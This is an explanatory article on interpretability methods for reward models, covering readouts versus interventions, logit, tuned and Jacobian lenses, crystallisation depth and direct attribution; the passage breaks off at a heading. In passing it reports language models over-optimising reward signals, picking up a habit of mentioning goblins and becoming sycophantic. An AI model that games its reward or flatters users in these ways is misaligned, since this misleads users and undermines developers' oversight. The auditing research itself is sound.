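# Disagreement between observational readouts and causal interventions in interpretability

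## Reward models, their components and two ways to measure them

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. Much of this work involves identifying which parts matter for a given output. Researchers can run the network unchanged and measure how much each part contributed, or they can change a part and see how the output changes. The two methods often rank the same parts differently.

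Reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers during its training, show this disagreement clearly. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which has 32 layers, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For one pair of answers, one more helpful than the other, Nadaf read off how much each part contributed to the difference in score. The last three MLPs contributed most, with 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. Nadaf then replaced each part's output on the better answer with its output on the worse one. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the score most, by 30.31 points, followed by the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention part (6.09). The late MLPs had almost no effect, so the choice of method would determine which end of the network someone auditing this model for a bias examined first.

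### What a reward model is for

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, because RLHF needs far more judgements than people could supply.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the method still used to train reward models. OpenAI took a language model, removed the final layer that produces words, and trained the rest to output a single number. Paid labelers supplied the training data by ranking between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking was split into *preference pairs*, which consist of a prompt and two responses, one preferred to the other.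 The labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the preference labels were noisy.

To learn from such pairs, the reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the other. The rule sets the probability that a person picks $y_w$ at

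$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the *preference gap*. If the gap is 0, the model gives even odds and the loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a probability of about 88% and a loss of 0.13, while a gap of 2 in the wrong direction gives a loss of 2.13. Adding 100 points to every score wouldn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the gap. A single score therefore means little on its own, so most analyses of reward models try to explain the gap.

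The recipe has changed little as reward models have grown. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applies the same loss to a reward model with 72 billion parameters, twelve times the size of InstructGPT's. A single pass over the preference data gave the best results.

The reward model then goes to work on a second network, the language model under training. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the InstructGPT recipe the quantity to maximise is, leaving out an optional term,

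$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the current language model gives to the response, $\pi_0$ is the probability that it gave before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term holds the language model near its starting point. Its purpose is to limit over-optimisation, in which the language model finds responses that the reward model scores highly and people would not.

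The penalty doesn't remove the problem. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to one reward signal, meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. The signal favoured outputs with the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate when that personality was off. OpenAI did not specify whether a reward model of the kind described here produced the signal. A more harmful case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

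Nadaf goes further, writing that a language model inherits a reward model's wrong preferences exactly and often amplified. "Exactly" is too strong, given the penalty term and the way the goblins spread beyond the setting that rewarded them. But the worry is sound, because even good reward models have faults to pass on. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, in *One Bias After Another*, found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. Testing a reward model on preference pairs shows how often it picks the better response, but not why. A model that favours correct answers and one that favours long answers will agree whenever the correct answer is also the longer one. In such cases, researchers want to examine the model's internals.

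### From tokens to a score

Nearly all current reward models are transformers, the same type of network as the language models they grade. A transformer splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers (4,096 in the Skywork model), and the vectors pass through a stack of layers.

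A layer does two things. Its attention part lets each token position collect information from other positions, but only from earlier ones. Its MLP then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it to what is already there, so that the vector at any depth is the starting vector plus everything that the parts so far have added. This running vector is the *residual stream*. A *component* is one attention or MLP part whose output goes into the stream (attention parts divide further into parallel heads, and some studies treat each head as a component). The Skywork model has 64 components, two in each of its 32 layers, with the layers numbered from 0 to 31. At a given position, the stream after the last layer is

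$$h_{\text{final}} = h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell=0}^{31} \left(\text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell\right),$$

where $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the token's starting vector.

Before the network uses this sum, a *final normalisation* divides the vector by a measure of its overall size. For a fixed input, this is little more than multiplication by a constant, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats it that way. But the constant depends on every component, so changing one component also rescales the contributions of all the others.

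Up to this point a language model and a reward model have the same design. A language model next multiplies the normalised vector by an *unembedding matrix*, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and so obtains a score for each possible next token. A reward model has a *reward head* instead, a single row of weights $w_r$:

$$r = w_r \cdot \text{norm}(h_{\text{final}}) + b_r.$$

The constant $b_r$ cancels out of the preference gap. The dot product measures how far the vector points in the direction $w_r$, so one fixed direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions determines the score. Analysts of reward models therefore don't have to choose which next tokens to compare, as analysts of language models do.

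The head reads the vector at the last token, the only position from which attention can reach the entire prompt and response. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), developers following the standard recipe discard the outputs at all other positions, both in training and in use. The loss therefore doesn't require scores at earlier positions to be meaningful. It doesn't require this at intermediate layers either, so anyone who applies $w_r$ there is assuming that the direction has the same meaning as at the final layer.

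### Reading off and replacing

A *readout* is any measurement that a researcher computes from an undisturbed run. The simplest readout for a reward model is the dot product of a component's output at the last token with $w_r$. An *intervention* changes an internal activation (the value that some part of the network produces on a given input), reruns the rest of the model from there, and compares the new score with the old. Lincroft and colleagues summarize the contrast by saying that observational techniques show what a model represents and interventional techniques show what it uses. This summary works well for a beginner, but it needs a qualification here. The dot product with $w_r$ measures a term in the sum that produces the score, so in one sense the model does use that term. The readout leaves out the effects that the component has through other components.

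That omission can be large, because every component writes to a stream that all later components read. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections among the 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, a language model with only twelve layers. A component's *direct effect* is the part of its effect on the score that travels along the residual stream to the reward head without passing through any later component. Its *total effect* is the whole change in the score when the component changes and everything after it responds. Dot-product readouts approximate the direct effect. An ordinary intervention measures the total effect, because it lets the rest of the computation proceed as usual.

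This partly explains the Skywork result. The first MLP may write very little in the direction $w_r$, but 62 later components take input from a stream that contains its output, so replacing that output disturbs nearly everything downstream. One would therefore expect a small readout and a large intervention effect.

The last MLP is harder to explain. It had the largest readout of all 64 components, yet replacing it had almost no effect. Its direct and total effects are the same, because only the normalisation and the reward head come after it. Nadaf attributes the weak effects of late MLPs to parallel paths that compensate for the loss, but no component after the last MLP could respond to the change. The normalisation and the choice of token positions are likelier explanations. Nadaf's readout covered only the last token, whereas the replacement ran from the first token up to the length of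 the shorter of the two texts.

### Comparing two rankings

To say how far two methods disagree over many components, researchers usually turn to Spearman's rank correlation coefficient, written $\rho$. It discards the measured values and keeps only their order. Take four components with invented scores:

| Component | Readout | Rank | Effect of replacement | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
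| Last MLP | 5.0 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Next-to-last MLP | 2.0 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 4 |
| A middle attention part | 0.5 | 3 | 3.0 | 2 | 1 |
| First MLP | 0.1 | 4 | 30.0 | 1 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For $n$ items without ties, with $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{4 \times 15} = -0.8.$$

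Identical orders give +1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values around 0. Studies of this kind generally rank components by absolute size, so a component that strongly lowers the score also counts as important. Nadaf ranked them this way, and the average over three Skywork pairs was −0.26.

The coefficient depends only on rank order. If the first MLP in the table had moved the score by 300 points instead of 30, $\rho$ would still be −0.8. A swap between first and second place also has the same weight as a swap between 60th and 61st, although an auditor cares a great deal about the first swap and hardly at all about the second. When most of the 64 components have tiny effects, their mostly accidental order can dominate the result.

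The result also depends on what the correlation is computed across. Barez and colleagues recommend checking importance scores against interventions with Spearman's coefficient or with Pearson's, which uses the values themselves, but their formula correlates across inputs for one component at a time. A readout could score well on that test and still rank the components wrongly, for instance if it tracked how each component's importance varied across inputs but overstated the importance of late components tenfold.

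### Why researchers use readouts at all

An intervention, unlike a readout, can show what would happen to the score without a given component. Readouts remain in use mainly because they are fast. Nadaf reports that on a single A100 graphics processor, direct attribution (the dot-product readout for every component) takes about 10 seconds per preference pair on the Skywork model, while replacing each of the 64 components in turn takes about 30 minutes. One undisturbed run per response supplies all the readouts, but every replacement needs a fresh run. Some of the gap must come from the software, since 64 extra runs of a model this size shouldn't take half an hour on an A100, but intervening on every component will always take many times longer than a readout.

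This difference in speed determines which measurements are practical on a whole dataset. Nadaf's collection held about 695 pairs per model. At the reported speeds, direct attribution on all of them would take about two hours, and the full set of replacements would take about two weeks. Nadaf ran the readouts on up to 200 pairs in each category and the replacements on one pair in each of three categories.

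Readouts are also convenient because they don't require choosing what to put in a component's place, a choice that can change an intervention's result considerably. They are fast enough to use while a reward model is still in training. Nadaf proposes running one on a fixed set of test pairs at regular intervals during training, as part of a warning system for emerging faults.

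## Lenses: decoding the model's intermediate layers

A lens is a readout that decodes the residual stream partway through a network as if it were close to the output. It turns each layer's vector into a ranked list of tokens in a language model, or a provisional score in a reward model. Applying it at every layer gives a curve that shows how the output develops, using a single run with no interventions.

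Write $h_\ell$ for the stream at one token position after layer $\ell$, and $F_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to it. The final vector is then

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \sum_{k > \ell} F_k.$$

A lens has $h_\ell$ and needs a stand-in for the later layers. The lenses differ in what they use.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It sets every later $F_k$ to zero and applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding matrix $W_U$:

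$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_\ell).$$

The results are logits, the raw token scores that the model normally converts into probabilities. The method requires no fitting. It treats the later layers as the identity function, so it assumes that a direction has the same meaning at layer 10 as at the output.

On GPT-2 the assumption works reasonably well, and the decoded predictions move fairly steadily towards the final answer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that it often fails on several other open language models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens also systematically favoured some tokens. In most layers, the KL divergence between its average prediction and the final layer's was 4 to 5 bits,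 where zero means the two distributions are the same. For comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues give two reasons for these failures. Later layers add a nonzero amount on average, so setting their contributions to zero removes a constant that the output may depend on. Representations also drift, meaning the directions that carry information change from layer to layer.

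Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that applying the logit lens at the last token is equivalent to an ablation, because it gives exactly the output that the model would produce if every later layer wrote zero there. The readout therefore describes a truncated model, which was never trained to give sensible answers.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct both faults. For each layer they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$:

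$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The matrix translates the layer's directions into those of the final layer, and the constant approximates what later layers add on average. Training keeps the model frozen and minimises the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, so the lens is trained to match the model's prediction even when it is wrong. Fitting all the layers of a model takes under an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text much better than the logit lens and was far less biased.

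But the tuned lens's training objective favours anything that helps predict the final output, including correlations that reveal what later layers will compute. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. On one prompt, the model had to identify the planet Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" as its top token from 38% of the way through the network onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, so a researcher reading the top tokens would miss the intermediate step.

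In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from $b_\ell$. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the two lenses gave almost the same predictions. Because $b_\ell$ is the same for every input, the improvement in those layers provides no information about the text the model is processing.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in the same work, replaces the later layers with a matrix computed from derivatives. A Jacobian is a table of partial derivatives. Here it records how a tiny change in each coordinate of the stream at layer $\ell$ would change each coordinate of the final stream. Write $D_\ell(t,t')$ for the table that links position $t$ at layer $\ell$ to position $t'$ in the final stream. The lens uses an average of these tables:

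$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[D_\ell(t,t')\big], \qquad \text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

The average runs over starting positions $t$, positions $t' \ge t$, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can pick up a word that the model may use later in the text. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

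The method assumes that the effects of small changes predict the effects of whole vectors, and that one matrix per layer works for every context. It can show only concepts with single-token names, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. On the Mars prompt, it returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens also returned "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it produced fragments such as "vah" in lower layers.

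Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to compute. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept most reliably on every set, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them, and the tuned lens came last. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, and the Jacobian lens was worst. The right lens therefore depends on whether a researcher wants to predict the output or see the steps leading to it.

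This difference matters for interpreting a failed independent attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium. The replicator fitted the lens on 30 text sequences, then compared how highly it and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Refitting on 150 sequences changed little. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the fit improved the rank the Jacobian lens typically gave the token in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still ranked it much higher.

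The result is weaker than it looks, because the Jacobian lens also came last at next-token recovery in Sonnet 4.5. The replicator didn't test whether the lens recovers intermediate concepts or whether intervening on its directions changes answers. The models had only 124 and 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The small fitting set is a less convincing explanation, since ten sequences were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both other lenses at finding intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5. The Jacobian lens also did worse on GPT-2 at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, where averaging over later positions should have helped. Another outside group reproduced several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on 25 sequences, so the method may need a larger model.

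### Testing lenses by intervention

A lens may decode a concept that the model never uses. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the part of the residual stream that the lens reads and check whether the model's output changes.

Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens with a method that they call *causal basis extraction*. They search the stream at one layer for the direction $v$ whose removal most changes the lens's output. Removing a direction means setting the stream's value along it to the average over the dataset. The direction's influence on a function $f$, here the lens, is

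$$\text{influence}(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(h \text{ without } v)\big)\right].$$

They then repeat the search, each time allowing only directions at right angles to those already found. Finally, they remove each direction from the model's own stream, at every token position, and measure how much the model's output changes. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, which has 24 layers, the directions' influence on the lens and their influence on the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large influence on the lens and a small one on the model.

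That correlation isn't directly comparable to Nadaf's average of −0.26 on Skywork, because Belrose and colleagues ranked directions within one late layer, while Nadaf ranked components across the whole network. A lens could rank the directions at layer 18 perfectly without showing whether layer 2 matters more than layer 18. The model also responded to directions that the lens hardly used, and even the weakest changed its output by at least 0.002 bits.

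Two changes of equal size can favour different tokens, so Belrose and colleagues ran a *stimulus-response* test on Pythia 160M. At one token position at a time, they replaced the part of the stream along the lens's ten most influential directions with its value from another text. They then compared the resulting change in the lens's prediction (the stimulus) with the change in the model's (the response), using a cosine similarity over log-probabilities that gives rare tokens little weight. Agreement rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

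Li and Janson proposed an alternative, the optimal constant attention (OCA) lens, which keeps the model's later MLPs and replaces only the later attention outputs at the last token with constants. They chose the constants to keep the prediction as close as possible to the model's own. The last token then receives no information from other positions after layer $\ell$, so the lens shows what its stream already contains. On the 48-layer GPT-2-XL, the OCA lens's prediction loss fell below 0.01 around layer 35, a level the tuned lens didn't reach even at the last layer.

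They then tested faithfulness by removing single directions from the last token's residual stream. For each removal, they compared the change in the lens's output with the change in the model's, in both size and direction. The OCA lens matched the model better than the tuned lens did at all layers, and again under four other kinds of perturbation. This fits the suspicion that the tuned lens relies partly on correlations that the model doesn't use. The drawback is that the OCA lens itself contains more of the network's nonlinear computation, which it is supposed to explain.

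For the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged one concept for another. Each token has a direction in the stream at layer $\ell$, given by its row of $W_U J_\ell$. Take the directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ for two tokens, put them side by side in a matrix $V$, and compute how much of each the stream contains, $c = V^{+}h$ (where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$). If $P$ swaps the two entries of $c$, the new stream is

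$$h' = h + V(Pc - c).$$

The swap leaves everything outside the two directions unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", swapping "spider" for "ant" at all token positions changed Sonnet 4.5's top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swapping produced the answer matching the new word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

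The direction for "spider" might contain a little of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by swapping the answers themselves at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model computes the animal before the number of legs. The original swaps succeeded substantially less often on all three models when they used directions from the logit and tuned lenses. On the two-step prompts, removing a Jacobian-lens direction changed the output distribution about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction.

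In a broader ablation, Gurnee and colleagues tested which tasks depend on these directions. At each token position, they removed the ten strongest Jacobian-lens directions across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. With the widest band, accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero on two-step questions but barely dropped on sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions.

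Other experiments in the same work test whether the model uses what the lens displays. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in its Jacobian-lens readout whether the task was to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the text or find a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed its answer when it had to name the language, and made it offer Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when continuing the text, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages, so a concept can be equally visible in the readout during two tasks but affect the model's output in only one of them.

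The lens can also miss information that the model uses. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with a fixed line width, it broke lines at about the right place, which requires some record of line length. Yet number tokens were essentially absent from the lens across eleven passages. They appeared when the model had to state the count, and swapping them then changed its answer.

### Whether the Jacobian lens is still an observation

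The Jacobian lens is a readout by the definition used here, because once a researcher has $J_\ell$, applying it takes one undisturbed run and a matrix multiplication per layer. But $J_\ell$ consists of derivatives, which describe the effects of very small interventions, so the lens has a causal component that the tuned lens lacks.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove a result that seems to remove the distinction. Let $f$ be the function from the stream $h$ to the final vector, and suppose that $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution. Then

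$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the slope of an ordinary least-squares regression, which a researcher could compute from undisturbed runs alone. If the equation held in a real transformer, the derivatives would add no causal information.

Real activations aren't Gaussian, however. On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from this and from the network's nonlinearity grow with distance from the output, which may explain why the lens fails in early layers. The theorem also treats the final vector as a function of one position's stream, whereas attention brings in other positions. Write $z$ for the streams at those positions and $F(h,z)$ for the rest of the network. Even when $h$ and $z$ are jointly Gaussian, the regression slope is

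$$\text{Cov}(F,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial h}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}\right]\text{Cov}(z,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The Jacobian lens estimates only the term with $\partial F/\partial h$. The regression's estimate for $h$ also includes the contributions of correlated positions, which is omitted-variable bias. So the Jacobian lens contains causal information that a regression doesn't, but only about average effects across the fitting texts. As the Spanish passages demonstrate, it can't show that a concept caused the answer to a particular prompt.

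Position pairs also contribute unevenly to the average. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total size of the Jacobians, and that using only the strongest 10% to 20% of positions made the lens better at recovering intermediate concepts.

A lens's output also depends on the text used to fit it. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted one Jacobian lens to Ministral-3-8B on English text and another on Chinese text. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, although they were decoding identical vectors. Refitting on different text in the same language changed the top token for at most 10% of prompts. Some of the disagreement is superficial, since tokens in two languages can express the same idea. When He and colleagues broke the token scores down into features shared across the vocabulary, the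 same feature dominated both lenses' top tokens for up to 78% of prompts at one layer. Still, English words in a lens's output are not by themselves evidence that the model computes in English.

### The reward lens and crystallisation depth

The reward lens is the logit lens with the reward head in place of the unembedding matrix. Nadaf defines it at the last token as

$$\text{RewardLens}_\ell(x,y) = w_r \cdot h_\ell(x,y) + b_r.$$

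At each layer, the provisional preference gap is the lens's value for the preferred response minus its value for the other one. The *crystallisation depth* is the first layer, as a fraction of the network's depth, at which this gap reaches half its final value. For a pair of responses with a final gap of 6 points, it is the first layer where the gap reaches 3.

Nadaf measured it on Skywork and on ArmoRM, a second open reward model, which combines 19 objectives into its score. Each category contained 200 preference pairs, except verbosity, which had 95. The table gives means and standard deviations across pairs, and the average size of the final gap in each model's own units.

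| Category | Skywork depth | Skywork gap | ArmoRM depth | ArmoRM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 6.4 | 0.73 ± 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 9.4 | 0.78 ± 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 4.5 | 0.64 ± 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 5.2 | 0.68 ± 0.24 | 0.05 |

On Skywork, a preference typically becomes visible around layer 28, with three or four layers left. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the model assembles a single preference mechanism near the output. On ArmoRM, preferences become visible earlier and at more variable depths, which Nadaf attributes to the model's many objectives.

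ArmoRM's result may have a simpler explanation. Its four categories fall in the same order by depth as by size of gap, with correctness lowest on both and safety highest. When the final gap is small, a chance fluctuation in an early layer can exceed half of it, and the definition counts the first crossing even if the curve later falls back. The two orders would match by chance one time in 24, so the pattern is only suggestive. Nadaf could test this explanation by counting a crossing only if the gap stays above half its final size in every later layer.

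Nadaf also reports that the two models' curves have similar shapes, with correlations between 0.81 and 0.85 on one pair per category. That is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Every such curve ends at its full gap, and it starts at zero if both responses end in the same token, so even unrelated models would probably show a fairly high correlation.

Crystallisation depth shows when the preference becomes readable along $w_r$, which can be many layers after the model has computed it. Suppose attention in layer 9 detects an arithmetic mistake in one response and records it along a direction $u$ orthogonal to $w_r$. The reward lens shows no gap between the two responses until layer 31, where the MLP converts anything along $u$ into movement along $w_r$. The whole gap then appears at once, even though the model would score the two responses equally without the detection at layer 9.

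Something similar may happen in Skywork. On the one correctness pair where Nadaf replaced components, the three largest effects came from attention components in layers 11, 9 and 14, all less than halfway through the network, but the average crystallisation depth for correctness was 0.91.

A late crystallisation depth also does not independently confirm that late MLPs contribute most, because both results come from the same numbers. The lens's gap rises from one layer to the next by the sum of the contributions that direct attribution assigns to that layer's attention and MLP.

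Nadaf's formula may push the depth even later because, unlike the logit lens, it doesn't rescale the residual stream at each layer. The stream's norm usually grows from layer to layer, so the same degree of alignment with $w_r$ produces a smaller gap in an early layer than in a late one.

### What a better reward lens would need

Nadaf's reported experiments use only this plain projection. A tuned or Jacobian version would be easier to build for a reward model than for a language model, because a reward model outputs a single number.

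Leaving normalisation aside, a tuned reward lens would be a linear regression at each layer, predicting the final score from the residual stream at the last token. Its constant would cancel out of the preference gap, so it couldn't benefit from a constant alone, whereas the tuned lens does in early layers. But it could still pick up correlations. If longer responses tended to get higher scores, a regression at layer 5 would give weight to length whether or not later layers used it. An auditor looking for a length bias then couldn't tell whether the model used length to compute the score or length was only correlated with the score in the data.

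A Jacobian reward lens would use the average gradient of the score,

$$g_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial r}{\partial h_\ell}\right],$$

and read $g_\ell \cdot h_\ell$ at each layer. Backpropagation would supply this with one backward pass per text, compared with one for each of the 4,096 output dimensions in a language model of Skywork's width. In the example of the arithmetic mistake, $g_9$ would have a component along $u$, because later layers turn $u$ into score. The lens could then show the preference at layer 9, where the plain projection shows nothing. Its fitting texts would need to resemble the responses under audit, given how strongly the corpus affected the lenses on Ministral.

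Researchers might also try reusing a language model's tuned lens on a reward model trained from it. Belrose and colleagues moved a lens from LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The reused lens lost at most 0.3 bits per byte in accuracy, and on conversations it did as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. But Vicuna still predicts tokens, whereas a reward model is trained to give scores instead, so a reused lens would need its own causal tests before an auditor relied on it.

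## Attribution: dividing the output among components

The reward lens shows how the score builds up from layer to layer, while attribution divides the final score among the components. Two methods share the name. *Direct attribution* is a readout that multiplies each component's output at the last token by the unembedding matrix or by $w_r$. *Attribution patching* uses a gradient to estimate how the model's output would change if a component's activation were replaced by its value on another input. Activation patching makes that replacement and reruns the model.

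The terms "direct attribution" and "attribution patching" often appear together. In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) studied how the chat models Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct choose between "able" and "unable" to fill a gap in a sentence. They used direct attribution, which they call "logits attribution", to divide the output into a sum of terms and find which answer each attention layer favours. They used attribution patching to estimate the causal effects of the connections between components.

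### Deriving direct attribution

The score is $r = w_r \cdot \text{norm}(h_{\text{final}}) + b_r$. In Llama-type models the final normalisation divides the vector by a scale $s$ and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain:

$$\text{norm}(h) = \frac{g \odot h}{s(h)}, \qquad s(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_j h_j^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The gains $g$ are the same for every input, so they can be merged into the reward head by writing $\tilde w = g \odot w_r$. Substituting the residual sum for $h_{\text{final}}$ then gives

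$$r = \frac{1}{s}\left[\tilde w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\left(\tilde w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + \tilde w \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\right)\right] + b_r.$$

Each term is one component's direct attribution. Nadaf uses the same equation without $s$ and with $w_r$ in place of $\tilde w$.

The terms add up exactly for the run that produced $s$. But removing a component also changes $s$, so a term equals the component's direct effect only if $s$ is held at its original value.

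This can matter a lot. For example, suppose the stream has two coordinates, $\tilde w = (10, 0)$, $b_r = 0$, and $s$ is the length of the vector. The embedding and two components add up to $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so the score is $30/5 = 6$.

| Part | Output | Direct attribution | Score without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 2 | 4.47 | 1.53 |
| Attention | (2, 0) | 4 | 2.43 | 3.57 |
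| MLP | (0, 4) | 0 | 10 | −4 |

The attributions add up to 6, as they should. The MLP gets none of the credit because it writes at right angles to $\tilde w$. Yet it lengthens the vector and so shrinks everyone else's contribution, and removing it raises the score from 6 to 10. By absolute size it comes last in the attribution ranking and first in the ranking by direct effect. In general, for a component with output $c$,

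$$\text{attribution} - \text{direct effect} = \tilde w \cdot (h - c)\left[\frac{1}{s(h-c)} - \frac{1}{s(h)}\right],$$

where $h$ is the final stream. The error is therefore large when a component changes the vector's length a lot and the other components contribute a lot to the score.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, they compared direct attribution with the change in the correct next token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They also replaced the normalisation's changing scale with a constant, one layer at a time, fine-tuning the model in between. In the resulting model the error was zero, as it must be when the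 scale is constant.

The 49% doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because it concerns a single logit, whereas in a preference gap the errors on the two responses partly cancel. It also measures sizes, not ranks. Still, some components work mainly through the scale. GPT-2 Medium has "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but push all logits about equally. Replacing the activity of any of the top three with its average raised the original model's prediction loss but had no effect in the version with constant scales.

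For the Skywork readout, Nadaf describes taking $w_r$ straight from the reward head, multiplying it by the raw component outputs, and absorbing the normalisation only "conceptually". Nadaf also describes testing that the contributions plus $b_r$ match the model's own score to floating-point precision. Raw projections would generally fail that test, so the code may apply the normalisation in a step that the description omits.

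If the code does use raw projections, the ranking could be wrong. Leaving out $s$ doesn't affect the ranking for a single response, because the omission scales every contribution by the same factor. But the two responses in a preference pair each have their own $s$. For example, if a component's raw projection is 10 on the preferred response, where $s = 5$, and 6 on the other, where $s = 2$, the raw difference is +4, but the component's real contribution to the gap is $2 - 3 = -1$. Leaving out the gains is worse, since it changes the direction of the projection. Nadaf reports that crystallisation depth hardly depends on where the normalisation is applied, but doesn't report a similar check for the ranking of components.

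### What direct attribution leaves out

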